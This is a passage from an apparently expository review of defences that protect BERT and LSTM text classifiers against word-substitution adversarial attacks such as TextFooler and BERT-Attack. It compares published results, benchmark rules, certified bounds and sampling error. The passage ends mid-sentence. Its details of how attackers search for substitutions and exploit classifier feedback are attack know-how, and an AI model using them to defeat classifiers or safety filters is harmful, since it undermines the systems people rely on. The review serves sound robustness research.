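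v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a point close to "excellent". ASCC adjusts the weights along the gradient to raise the loss. The weights pass through a softmax, which keeps the point inside the hull, so the method needs no projection.

Most points in the hull still match no word, so ASCC penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ. Equal weights on three synonyms have an entropy of 1.10, the weights above have 0.64, and a weight of 1 on a single word has zero. The penalty therefore pushes the search towards real substitutions. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, removing the penalty lowered accuracy under PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%.

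They argue for the hull on the grounds that a ball of fixed radius, as in FreeLB, can miss some synonyms and include space that contains none. On IMDB under the genetic attack, an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, scored 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with ball-based training and 79.0% with ASCC. The best earlier defence in their comparison reached 75.0%, on a different kind of network. These main tests did not include BERT.

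Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) also uses the hull, but picks points in it at random. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw each point's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. The distribution's settings control whether the points lie near single words or in the middle of the hull. During training, DNE also moves the points a few steps along the gradient to make them harder to classify.

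To classify a text, DNE makes 16 copies, again replaces each word's embedding in every copy with a random point from the word's hull, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has replaced "superb" with "sumptuous", DNE samples around "sumptuous", whose synonyms may include words such as "lavish" that are not synonyms of "superb". Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull, which also includes the synonyms of each synonym. Accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 75.4%. It fell by 45.0 points without the larger hull and by 9.4 points without the averaged copies.

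The paper's only BERT results are for SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. Under the genetic attack, accuracy was 19.9% with no defence, 58.2% with training on adversarial examples and 61.6% with DNE. The gap between the two defences was far wider for an LSTM on IMDB, which scored 32.0% with adversarial training and 77.2% with DNE.

### Random copies at prediction time

Averaging over altered copies can also work with whole words, and the best-known version is *SAFER* (2020). It makes many copies of an incoming text, replaces the words in each copy at random from their synonym lists, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. An attacker's chosen word survives in only some of the copies. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that the method works with any classifier because it does not depend on the network's internal structure.

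Zhou and colleagues included a scheme similar to SAFER as a baseline. It swapped every word for a random synonym in training and at prediction, and combined the scores of the copies. On SNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 42.6% to 72.7%, one point above DNE. Under the genetic attack it reached only 27.0%, compared with DNE's 61.6%. They built this baseline to show the advantage of hulls, so it is weak evidence about SAFER, but it shows that random swaps can work well against one attack and poorly against another.

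RanMASK (Zeng and colleagues, 2021) needs no synonyms. It makes hundreds of copies of a text, replaces a random selection of words in each with BERT's mask symbol, and combines the predictions. In *RMLM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested it on BERT to compare it with their own method. RanMASK raised accuracy from 1.8% to 51.6% on IMDB under TextFooler, with no loss of clean accuracy, but only from 45.1% to 45.5% on AG News under PWWS.

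A system that combines its copies by counting votes gives a score-based attacker coarser feedback than one that averages probabilities, which can make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Rewriting or flagging suspicious words

RMLM, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, damages each incoming text once and then repairs it:

1. The system picks about a quarter of the word pieces at random. It replaces half of these with WordNet synonyms, a fifth with the mask symbol and a fifth with an "unknown" symbol or a random piece, and leaves the rest alone.
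2. A second BERT model, fine-tuned to undo this kind of damage, rewrites the text. It samples from the likely words, so the same text can come out differently each time.
3. The system classifies two rewrites. If the classifier is confident about both but gives them different labels, the system flags the text as adversarial. Otherwise it returns the more certain of the two predictions.

The attacker only ever sees probabilities for a rewritten text, so it is hard to tell which swap worked. The tests used 1,000 texts per dataset and set no limit on queries or changed words:

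| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, RMLM | Under TextFooler, undefended | Under TextFooler, RMLM | Under BERT-Attack, undefended | Under BERT-Attack, RMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.6% | 92.3% | 1.8% | 54.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| AG News | 94.4% | 94.1% | 39.0% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 48.1% |
| SST-2 | 91.0% | 87.9% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Much of RMLM's gain against BERT-Attack came from flagging. Without it, RMLM scored 27.2% on AG News and 5.2% on SST-2, both below the undefended model. But the test is harsher than most because it doesn't limit how many words an attack can change. BERT-Attack changed an average of 64% of the words to defeat RMLM on IMDB, and a review with that many substitutions is unlikely to keep its meaning.

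Wang and colleagues also tried to break their own defence, which few developers of these methods did. They extended PWWS to insert special symbols, such as the mask, that the repairing model would turn into new words. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 33.4% on IMDB and from 76.3% to 46.4% on AG News, though the attack needed over 40% more queries.

A detector can also leave the text alone and just decide whether to trust it. One older detector, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms. This works less well when the attacker does not use rare words. Another, WDR, deletes each word in turn and watches how the confidence changes, so it needs one query per word. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, reduced this to two queries per text with the help of ELECTRA, a language model that learned in pretraining to spot words that another model had replaced. RTD-Guard works as follows:

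1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word piece, the probability that someone has replaced it.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious pieces.
3. The classifier labels both the original and the masked text, and the detector calculates S = (p − pₘ)². Here p is the classifier's confidence in its original label, and pₘ is its confidence in that same label after masking.
4. If S is above 0.09, a change in confidence of about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

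In one of the paper's examples, an attacker had altered a sports story so that the classifier labelled it science and technology with 0.63 confidence. After masking, the classifier labelled it sports with 0.98 confidence, which leaves at most 0.02 for science and technology. S is therefore at least (0.63 − 0.02)², or 0.37, and the detector flags the story.

RTD-Guard scored best in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It caught 97.5% of the AG News texts altered by TextFooler, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine texts. Where attacks are rare, most of the texts flagged at that setting would be genuine. RTD-Guard processed 2,444 texts in 35.3 seconds, compared with 384.1 seconds for WDR.

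The altered texts came from an existing collection of attacks on undefended BERT, so none of the attacks were designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose substitutions that ELECTRA scores as natural. These figures measure detection of known attacks and are not comparable with accuracy under attack.

### What the proofs guarantee

For a certified defence, certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted substitution changes the label. This figure does not depend on how well an attacker searches. The guarantee covers only the substitutions defined as permitted.

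Interval bound propagation, which Jia et al. and Huang et al. applied to word substitutions in 2019, puts a box around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, running from the lowest to the highest value of each component. The method then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce from anything in the box. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of listed synonyms can change the answer. Developers train the network to improve this worst case.

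The box contains far more than the synonyms. Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the embeddings (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5), and the classifier calls a review positive when 2a − b is above zero, where a and b are the two components. All three words score 0.3. The box also contains the point (0.2, 0.5), which scores −0.1, so the proof fails even though no synonym changes the answer. Dong and colleagues note that the unnecessary space grows with the depth of the network and exponentially with the number of components.

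Ivgi and Berant say that interval bounds become too loose to be practical in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Zhou and colleagues left the BERT entries for interval bounds blank because it was unclear whether the method could be applied. In their tests with a smaller, convolutional network on IMDB, interval bounds raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 2.0% to 70.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.2% to 79.6%. The proof covers only the attacker's permitted words, which in this line of work are usually the eight nearest neighbours of each word in an adjusted table of word vectors.

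Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that works for BERT because it uses only the predictions on the random copies. SAFER's version depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. Suppose every list has ten words and the system draws from each evenly. If the attacker replaces "superb" with "excellent" and their lists share nine words, the two sets of copies are 90% alike, so the share of copies voting for any label can change by at most 10 points. With three such replacements, the limit is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 points. The label cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice this limit. The guarantee covers only swaps within the stated lists, so it does not apply to an attacker such as BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from elsewhere.

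RanMASK needs no list, because a masked word has no effect whatever the attacker put there. The guarantee instead limits how many words the attacker may replace. Suppose the system masks 36 words of a 40-word text in each copy and the attacker has replaced two words. The chance that a copy hides both is:

C(38, 4) / C(40, 4) = 0.81

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. At most 19% of the copies can therefore change their vote, so a label with more than 69% of the votes keeps its majority. If the attacker replaces seven words, more than half of the copies contain at least one of them, and this count cannot guarantee any label. TextFooler changed 22% of the words on AG News on average, which would be about nine words in a text of this length.

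Both methods estimate the vote shares from a limited number of random copies, so their guarantees hold only with high probability.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, proposed a different kind of bound. A growth bound matrix M lists, for each output i and input component j, a limit on how fast that output can change with that input. If a substitution shifts the embeddings by δ, then:

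|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

If the limits are 0.5 and 2, a shift of (0.2, 0.1) can change the output by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Training adds the sum of the entries in M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its inputs. On IMDB, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

The paper claims 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds. The same figures appear in its results for the particle-swarm attack, where the two methods scored 84.3% and 67.6%. Accuracy under one attack is weaker evidence than a proof. Small entries in M make a proof easier, but each text must still be checked, and the results do not include the share of texts that pass.

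Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, only 1.5 points below its clean accuracy. They derived the matrix for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer kind of sequence model, but not for BERT's own layers. The bound in this test therefore presumably covers only the part of the model on top of BERT, which makes the result hard to explain by the theory alone.

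### Which word list the defender needs

Bouri and Saoud criticise most certified defences for assuming that the defender has the attacker's synonym list, which they call unrealistic. Several of the uncertified methods depend on a list too:

| Method | What the defender uses to choose words |
|---|---|
| Augmentation and MixADA | The substitutions of the attack used for training |
| Online training | The same filtered synonym dictionary as the attacker |
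| A2T | Neighbours in a table of word vectors |
| ASCC and DNE | Synonym sets, eight neighbours per word |
| SAFER and interval bounds | Synonym lists, which also define the guarantee |
| RMLM | WordNet synonyms, for part of the random damage |
| RanMASK and RTD-Guard | No list |
| Growth bound matrices | No list in training, but a proof needs a limit on δ |

The synonym lists in this table help most when the attacker uses the same list. For DNE, Zhou and colleagues took the synonym sets from the paper that introduced the genetic attack, then used that attack as their main test. RMLM and PWWS both use WordNet, but RMLM gained no obvious advantage from this, scoring 47.6% on IMDB under PWWS and 54.7% under TextFooler.

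Yoo and Qi provide the best evidence on unfamiliar synonym lists, because they tested A2T against attacks that draw their words from other sources. On IMDB, A2T cut the success rate of PWWS from 87.5% to 70.9% and that of a particle-swarm attack using HowNet from 43.8% to 16.5%. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it cut these rates by only 1.7 and 8.4 percentage points.

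## The 2021 benchmark: eleven defences under the same three attacks

In the TextDefender benchmark, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences against the same three attacks under one set of rules, whereas Yoo and Qi tested one defence against several attacks. Ten of the eleven were published methods: data augmentation, MixADA, PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT, DNE, ASCC, SAFER and RanMASK. The eleventh was FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, which drops the projection and takes many more ascent steps.

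Four of the benchmark's eight authors had written the RanMASK paper earlier in 2021, and members of the group had also co-written the papers on DNE, TA-VAT and BERT-Attack. They were therefore comparing several of their own methods with other people's.

Li and colleagues applied each defence to a BERT classifier on AG News and on IMDB film reviews. They measured clean accuracy on each full test set, then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack.

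### The attacker's limits

All three attackers had to stay within four limits:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity between original and altered text | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Most synonyms per word | 50 | 50 |
| Largest share of words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Most queries | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words |

An attack may change up to 13 words and make up to 2,200 queries for a news item of average length (44 words), and up to 20 words and 10,400 queries for a review of average length (208 words).

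Li and colleagues chose the number of synonyms and the share of changed words by experiment. They ran five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT: the three in the benchmark, PWWS, and DeepWordBug, which only misspells words. On AG News they held the share of changed words at 30% and raised the number of synonyms from 10 to 70. Accuracy under attack fell as the number rose to 50 but hardly fell beyond that, so they chose 50. They chose the share of changed words in a similar way, trying 10% to 50% on AG News and 2% to 14% on IMDB.

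This procedure finds the point where more freedom stops helping an attacker against an undefended model. A defended model might still lose accuracy beyond that point, because it is harder to fool.

The limit of 50 queries per word is based on how greedy attacks work. A greedy attacker replaces each word at most once and tries at most 50 candidates for it, so the limit is almost enough for the whole search. It therefore had little effect on the three attacks, whose highest average was 662 queries per text on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB. The limit mainly ruled out slower searches. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues also tried a genetic attack and a particle-swarm attack, but both took very long and did poorly within the limit.

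The similarity limit of 0.84 comes from a mistake in TextFooler's original code. The code turned two sentences into vectors, measured the angle between them in radians, and accepted a swap if 1 minus the angle was at least 0.5. According to a comment in the source code of TextAttack, the toolkit on which Li and colleagues built their attacks, TextFooler's developers had forgotten to divide the angle by π. TextAttack does divide it, so the equivalent limit is:

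1 − 0.5/π = 0.841

In both versions the largest permitted angle is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.878, the limit that Hauser and colleagues list for TextFooler, so the two published figures give the same limit, one as an angle and the other as a cosine.

The rule is not strict. Morris and colleagues had to require a similarity of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences in their tightened version of TextFooler before people agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. Ivgi and Berant rejected TextFooler's rules for the same reason, after finding a film review in which it had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing". Some of the altered texts that count against a defence in the benchmark probably no longer mean the same thing, so a classifier that changes its label on them may be right.

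The common limits also changed the relative strength of the attacks. BERT-Attack reduced accuracy on AG News slightly more than TextFooler in the original papers, but less in the benchmark, where undefended BERT kept 27.2% accuracy under BERT-Attack and 19.1% under TextFooler. The common limits probably weakened BERT-Attack more because its original limit on sentence similarity had been far looser.

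TextBugger may have changed too. Li and colleagues say it took its replacements from word vectors, but do not say whether it could still misspell words.

### The defender's rules

DNE, ASCC and SAFER need a synonym list, and Li and colleagues did not let them use the attacker's. TextFooler and TextBugger took their synonyms from TextFooler's adjusted word vectors, while the defenders had to use GloVe, a standard set of word vectors without that adjustment. The two lists still overlapped by roughly half, since about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. BERT-Attack's candidates come from neither list.

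This rule did not restrict augmentation and MixADA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods require knowledge of the attack in advance, but they do not say which attack produced the training texts. Both methods may therefore have used information that DNE, ASCC and SAFER could not use.

For the defences that classify many random copies of a text, Li and colleagues averaged the raw scores of the copies, using 100 copies for AG News and 16 for IMDB. Counting votes instead would have made these defences look more robust than they are.

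They took most other settings from the original papers. FreeLB++ had no earlier paper, so they developed it on these two datasets, with 30 ascent steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. They write that they tuned all settings on separate development texts, but it is unclear how far this applied to the methods with published settings. If they ran plain FreeLB with the radius of 0.01 that they attribute to the FreeLB paper, they shifted the embeddings much less than Zhu and colleagues did on most tasks.

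### Results

These are the results for AG News, in order of accuracy under TextFooler. The last column shows how many queries TextFooler made per text.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 419 |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 405 |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 583 |
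| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 411 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 370 |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 350 |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 382 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 383 |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 368 |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 327 |
| PGD-K | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 354 |
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 317 |

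On IMDB, the undefended model did much worse and the order of the defences was different:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% | 1,026 |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 1,702 |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% | 605 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% | 606 |
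| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 1,223 |
| PGD-K | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 578 |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% | 1,493 |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% | 646 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 542 |
| Augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% | 837 |
| MixADA | 91.9% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% | 523 |
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 488 |

FreeLB++ ranks first in five of the six combinations of dataset and attack. The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where it ranks seventh of eleven, 7.7 points behind RanMASK and 2.1 points behind plain FreeLB.

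TextFooler made even the best defence, FreeLB++, misclassify 46.0% of the AG News texts and 51.0% of the IMDB texts that it had classified correctly before the attack.

### Which leads exceed the sampling error

Each accuracy under attack comes from 1,000 texts, so another random 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

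For FreeLB++ under TextFooler on AG News, p is 0.515 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is 1.6 points. About 95% of random samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the margin of error is 3.1 points either way.

A lead depends on two such figures, and both have errors. If each defence had its own random sample, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

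For accuracies between 40% and 50% this is about 2.2 points, so a lead has to exceed roughly 4.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These are the leads in the benchmark:

| Dataset and attack | First | Second | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | FreeLB++ | Augmentation | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| AG News, TextBugger | FreeLB++ | RanMASK | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | RanMASK | TA-VAT | 4.5 | 4.4 |
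| IMDB, TextFooler | FreeLB++ | SAFER | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | FreeLB++ | SAFER | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | FreeLB++ | SAFER | 1.4 | 4.3 |

FreeLB++ has a clear lead in three of the six combinations. On IMDB, its leads over SAFER under TextBugger and BERT-Attack are within the sampling error, although Li and colleagues write that it beat every existing method on that dataset "by a large margin". Its seventh place under BERT-Attack on AG News is also uncertain, because the defences ranked second to tenth lie within 5.9 points and FreeLB++ is no more than 3.2 points from either end of that group. RanMASK ranks first there, and its lead over FreeLB++ is larger than the sampling error, but its lead over TA-VAT only just exceeds it.

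The margins would be narrower if all the defences faced the same 1,000 texts, but Li and colleagues do not say whether they did. Two models tend to fail on the same hard texts, and those shared failures cancel out in a comparison. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, FreeLB++ still classified 399 reviews correctly and SAFER 385. On shared texts, that lead of 14 would exceed the margin only if the two models' results differed on no more than 50 of the 1,000 reviews, which is unlikely for two such different defences.

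Results vary with the random seed used for fine-tuning as well as with sampling. Li and colleagues give one figure for each defence without reporting repeated runs, while Ivgi and Berant averaged three runs for each of theirs.

In a later benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) criticise attacking only a small sample and argue for using the entire test set. On AG News, which has 7,600 test items, this would cut the margin of error for a single accuracy near 50% from 3.1 points to 1.1. It helps much less on the datasets Wang and Lin used, because their test sets have only 1,066 to 1,821 texts, and the smallest gives a margin of 3.0 points.

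### Defences that train on shifted embeddings

Plain FreeLB raised accuracy under attack by 9 to 19 points over the undefended model in all six combinations, without lowering clean accuracy. Each gain is at least twice the sampling margin, so Li and colleagues' description of the robustness gains from this kind of training as "very insignificant" makes sense only in comparison with FreeLB++.

The benchmark provides no evidence that TA-VAT's table of stored shifts helps against word substitutions. TA-VAT and FreeLB were never more than 2.5 points apart, and FreeLB was ahead in four of the six combinations. PGD-K trailed FreeLB by 4.5 to 6.8 points on AG News and by 0.7 to 4.0 points on IMDB.

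InfoBERT matched FreeLB on AG News within sampling error, but on IMDB it fell about 10 points behind under all three attacks. FreeLB also did better in the TextFooler test in the original InfoBERT paper.

FreeLB++ needs 30 forward and backward passes for each training update on AG News, compared with the two or three that Zhu and colleagues used for FreeLB. Once trained, it classifies a text as fast as ordinary BERT. SAFER and RanMASK, which average over random copies of a text, instead add computation during classification, running the classifier 100 times for every news item.

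### Augmentation and MixADA

Augmentation ranks second on AG News under TextFooler, at 38.6%, with RanMASK and MixADA about one percentage point behind. On IMDB, it ties with MixADA for last place, and its 7.4% under BERT-Attack is within sampling error of the undefended model's 5.8%.

Text length is a likely reason, because the added texts cover an even smaller part of the possible versions of a long review. MixADA's blending was meant to widen that coverage, but MixADA did not beat plain augmentation by more than 0.2 points in any combination, and under TextBugger it was clearly worse on both datasets.

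### Defences that use synonym lists or masking

ASCC lost the most accuracy on unaltered texts. It scored 2.2 points below the undefended model on AG News and 4.3 points below on IMDB, where the error rate rose from 7.9% to 12.2%. Under attack, it gained between 5.2 and 13.5 points. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of ASCC and DNE mainly to the difference between the attacker's and the defender's synonym lists, which they tested separately.

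Their summary that DNE and ASCC "perform poorly" fits AG News better than IMDB. On IMDB, DNE lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy but came third under TextBugger and fourth under BERT-Attack. TextFooler needed 1,223 queries per review to attack it, two and a half times as many as for the undefended model.

SAFER ranks in the middle on AG News and second on IMDB under all three attacks, gaining 29 to 35 points on IMDB. It did this with a synonym list that only partly matched the attacker's, and with 16 copies per review instead of 100.

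RanMASK did well on AG News, but its clean accuracy there was 2.8 points below the undefended model's because it hid 90% of the words in each copy. That leaves only four or five visible words in an average news item, which is enough to recognise a sports story but not to judge a review. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, the paper that introduced RanMASK, explain that a text's sentiment often depends on a few words, and that heavy masking hides all of them. They could not train a model on SST-2 with 90% of the words masked, so they chose 30%. Lighter masking leaves more of the attacker's words in each copy, which may be why RanMASK scored only 22.0% under TextFooler and 18.0% under TextBugger on IMDB.

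RanMASK's IMDB results also contain an inconsistency. An attack success rate and an accuracy under attack together imply how many texts the model classified correctly beforehand. For RanMASK under TextFooler, the success rate was 74.6%, so the 22.0% that survived were 25.4% of the texts attacked:

22.0% / (1 − 0.746) = 86.6%

The other two attacks give almost the same result, nearly 6 points below the reported clean accuracy of 92.3%. That gap is too large to come from randomly sampling 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues may have used different settings for the clean test and the attacks, so it is doubtful that RanMASK protects the classifier on IMDB without lowering its clean accuracy.

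The benchmark also does not measure provable robustness, the main advantage of SAFER and RanMASK. Using RoBERTa, Zeng and colleagues could certify more than half of the AG News texts against any change of five words. The benchmark's attacker may change 13 words in an average news item, so this result does not show how RanMASK should rank.

### How the gains compare with earlier tests

Several defences had already faced TextFooler in earlier papers, with BERT as the classifier. Their gains in the benchmark are often very different:

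| Defence and dataset | Earlier test | Earlier result | Gain | Benchmark result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, AG News | Zeng and colleagues | 5.6% to 47.3% | 41.7 | 19.1% to 37.9% | 18.8 |
| SAFER, AG News | Zeng and colleagues | 5.6% to 26.1% | 20.5 | 19.1% to 31.8% | 12.7 |
| MixADA, IMDB | Si and colleagues | 1.6% to 17.4% | 15.8 | 10.3% to 19.0% | 8.7 |
| Augmentation, IMDB | Si and colleagues | 1.6% to 3.1% | 1.5 | 10.3% to 19.0% | 8.7 |
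| TA-VAT, IMDB | Li and Qiu | 13.6% to 15.8% | 2.2 | 10.3% to 28.2% | 17.9 |

RanMASK kept less than half of its gain. A poor reimplementation cannot easily explain this, since the same researchers worked on both papers and both figures come from averaged scores with 90% of the words masked. But the undefended BERT scored 5.6% in one test and 19.1% in the other, so the two attacks were not equally strong. SAFER also had the advantage of using the attacker's own synonym table in its earlier test.

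TA-VAT's gain grew eightfold, probably because of the benchmark's 10% limit on changed words. In Li and Qiu's test, TextFooler changed 17.3% of the words on average to defeat TA-VAT. Under the benchmark's limit, many of those successful attacks would count as failures. A defence that forces the attacker to change more words therefore looks much better in the benchmark than in a test without a limit.

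### Why the order changed between the datasets

Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on IMDB to the length of the reviews, which gives attackers more combinations to search. Length explains the general drop, but not why SAFER rose to second place while augmentation fell from second place to last.

The tests on the two datasets differed in text length, task, the share of words the attacker could change, and the number of copies for SAFER, RanMASK and DNE. Two datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences. A developer with long texts in several topics, or with short reviews, would have to guess which ranking applies.

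### Defences missing from the benchmark

Li and colleagues include interval bound propagation in their overview of methods, with one version for LSTMs and one for transformers, but report no results for it. They give no reason, but a likely one is that its bounds are loose in BERT.

The benchmark also omits online training against word substitutions. Ivgi and Berant published their version in April 2021, seven months before the benchmark appeared at the EMNLP conference, and in their tests on IMDB it clearly beat FreeLB. The benchmark therefore cannot support its conclusion that training on shifted embeddings is the most effective defence, because it left out one of the strongest competitors. A2T, which came out at about the same time as the benchmark, is missing too.

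Li and colleagues also did not test any defence that rewrites or flags suspicious inputs. Their overview has no category for such methods, and RMLM and RTD-Guard did not yet exist.

Wang and Lin criticise the 2021 benchmark for covering only two text-classification datasets and only defences from before 2021. The criticism of the datasets is fair, but the date is slightly wrong, because the benchmark includes ASCC, RanMASK and FreeLB++, which are all from 2021.

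## Two conditions that inflated results: shared synonym lists and majority voting

Earlier tests often gave defences two advantages, access to the attacker's synonym list and majority voting. Li and colleagues allowed neither in their benchmark, but they also measured the affected defences on AG News with each advantage restored. Every comparison starts from undefended BERT, which kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler.

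### Losing the attacker's synonym list

These are the results for the three defences that need a synonym list. "Shared" means the defender used the attacker's adjusted word vectors, and "separate" means the defender had only the standard GloVe vectors.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, shared | Clean accuracy, separate | Under TextFooler, shared | Under TextFooler, separate | Under TextBugger, shared | Under TextBugger, separate |
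|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 93.8% | 94.3% | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 93.4% | 93.9% | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 91.4% | 92.3% | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Under TextFooler, SAFER gained 27.5 points over the undefended model with the shared synonym list and 12.7 with a separate one. With the same change, DNE's gain fell from 25.8 points to 9.6, and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. All three gains fell by more than half, and each drop was more than twice the sampling margin. Under TextBugger, DNE's gain fell from 18.7 points to 4.7, and the remaining gain barely exceeds the margin.

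Because the two lists overlapped, roughly half of the swaps that the defenders prepared for were still swaps that the attacker could make.

A defence depends more on the reverse figure, the share of the attacker's options that the defender prepared for. That share may be much smaller because the attacker's list is long. Suppose a defender lists eight synonyms for "superb", as the DNE and ASCC papers did, and the attacker considers 50. If six of the eight are also on the attacker's list, the defender has not prepared for the other 44. TextFooler's filters remove some of those, but the attacker tries every remaining candidate and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. If training has made the listed synonyms harmless, that word will usually be one the defender didn't list.

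*SAFER* can perform very differently depending on whether the attacker uses the same synonym lists. The method links words through chains of synonyms, so if "superb" is a synonym of "excellent" and "excellent" of "marvellous", all three are linked. It then makes random copies of the text, replacing each word with one of the words linked to it, up to the 100 closest. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, they all have the same set of replacements, so the attacker gains nothing by swapping "superb" for "marvellous". But if the attacker swaps in "sumptuous" and that word belongs to a different chain, every copy will contain a word from that chain instead.

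A defender cannot fix this by listing far more words. Raising SAFER's limit from 100 replacements to 1,000 cut the clean accuracy of a small convolutional network on IMDB from 88.1% to 67.5%, and its certified accuracy from 81.2% to 65.1%. Dong and colleagues tried treating all linked words as one word. This makes every listed swap harmless, but it also groups words with different meanings when a third word links them. The method's accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% with or without an attack, while ASCC's was 82.5% without an attack and 79.0% under the genetic attack.

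All three defences kept a third to a half of their gain, so some protection carried over to unlisted words. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, later ran the same defences against TextFooler under the benchmark's attack limits and measured gains on AG News of 7.6 points for SAFER, 5.7 for DNE and 3.5 for ASCC. The small gains in the benchmark were therefore not specific to one implementation.

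Li and colleagues recommend that future studies assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list, because nobody can limit which synonyms an attacker uses. A defender who expects TextFooler can download its public word vectors, but an attacker can change lists in minutes, while the defender has to retrain the classifier. The shared-list figures are therefore best read as results against an attack that the defender predicted correctly.

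### Why vote counts give an attacker little to follow

Defences such as SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of a text. They can then average the copies' raw scores for each label (a logit-summed ensemble) or count how many copies choose each label (a majority-vote ensemble). In a vote, a copy that is 99% confident counts the same as one that is 60% confident.

In this invented example, a system makes 100 copies of each text it receives, and the attacker sees either the averaged probability or the number of votes.

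| Text sent to the system (invented) | Averaged probability of "positive" | Votes for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| A gripping story with superb acting | 0.96 | 100 |
| A gripping story with acting | 0.90 | 100 |
| A story with superb acting | 0.93 | 100 |
| A gripping story with sumptuous acting | 0.78 | 100 |
| A poignant story with superb acting | 0.81 | 100 |
| A poignant story with sumptuous acting | 0.41 | 30 |

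A greedy attacker such as TextFooler proceeds as follows:

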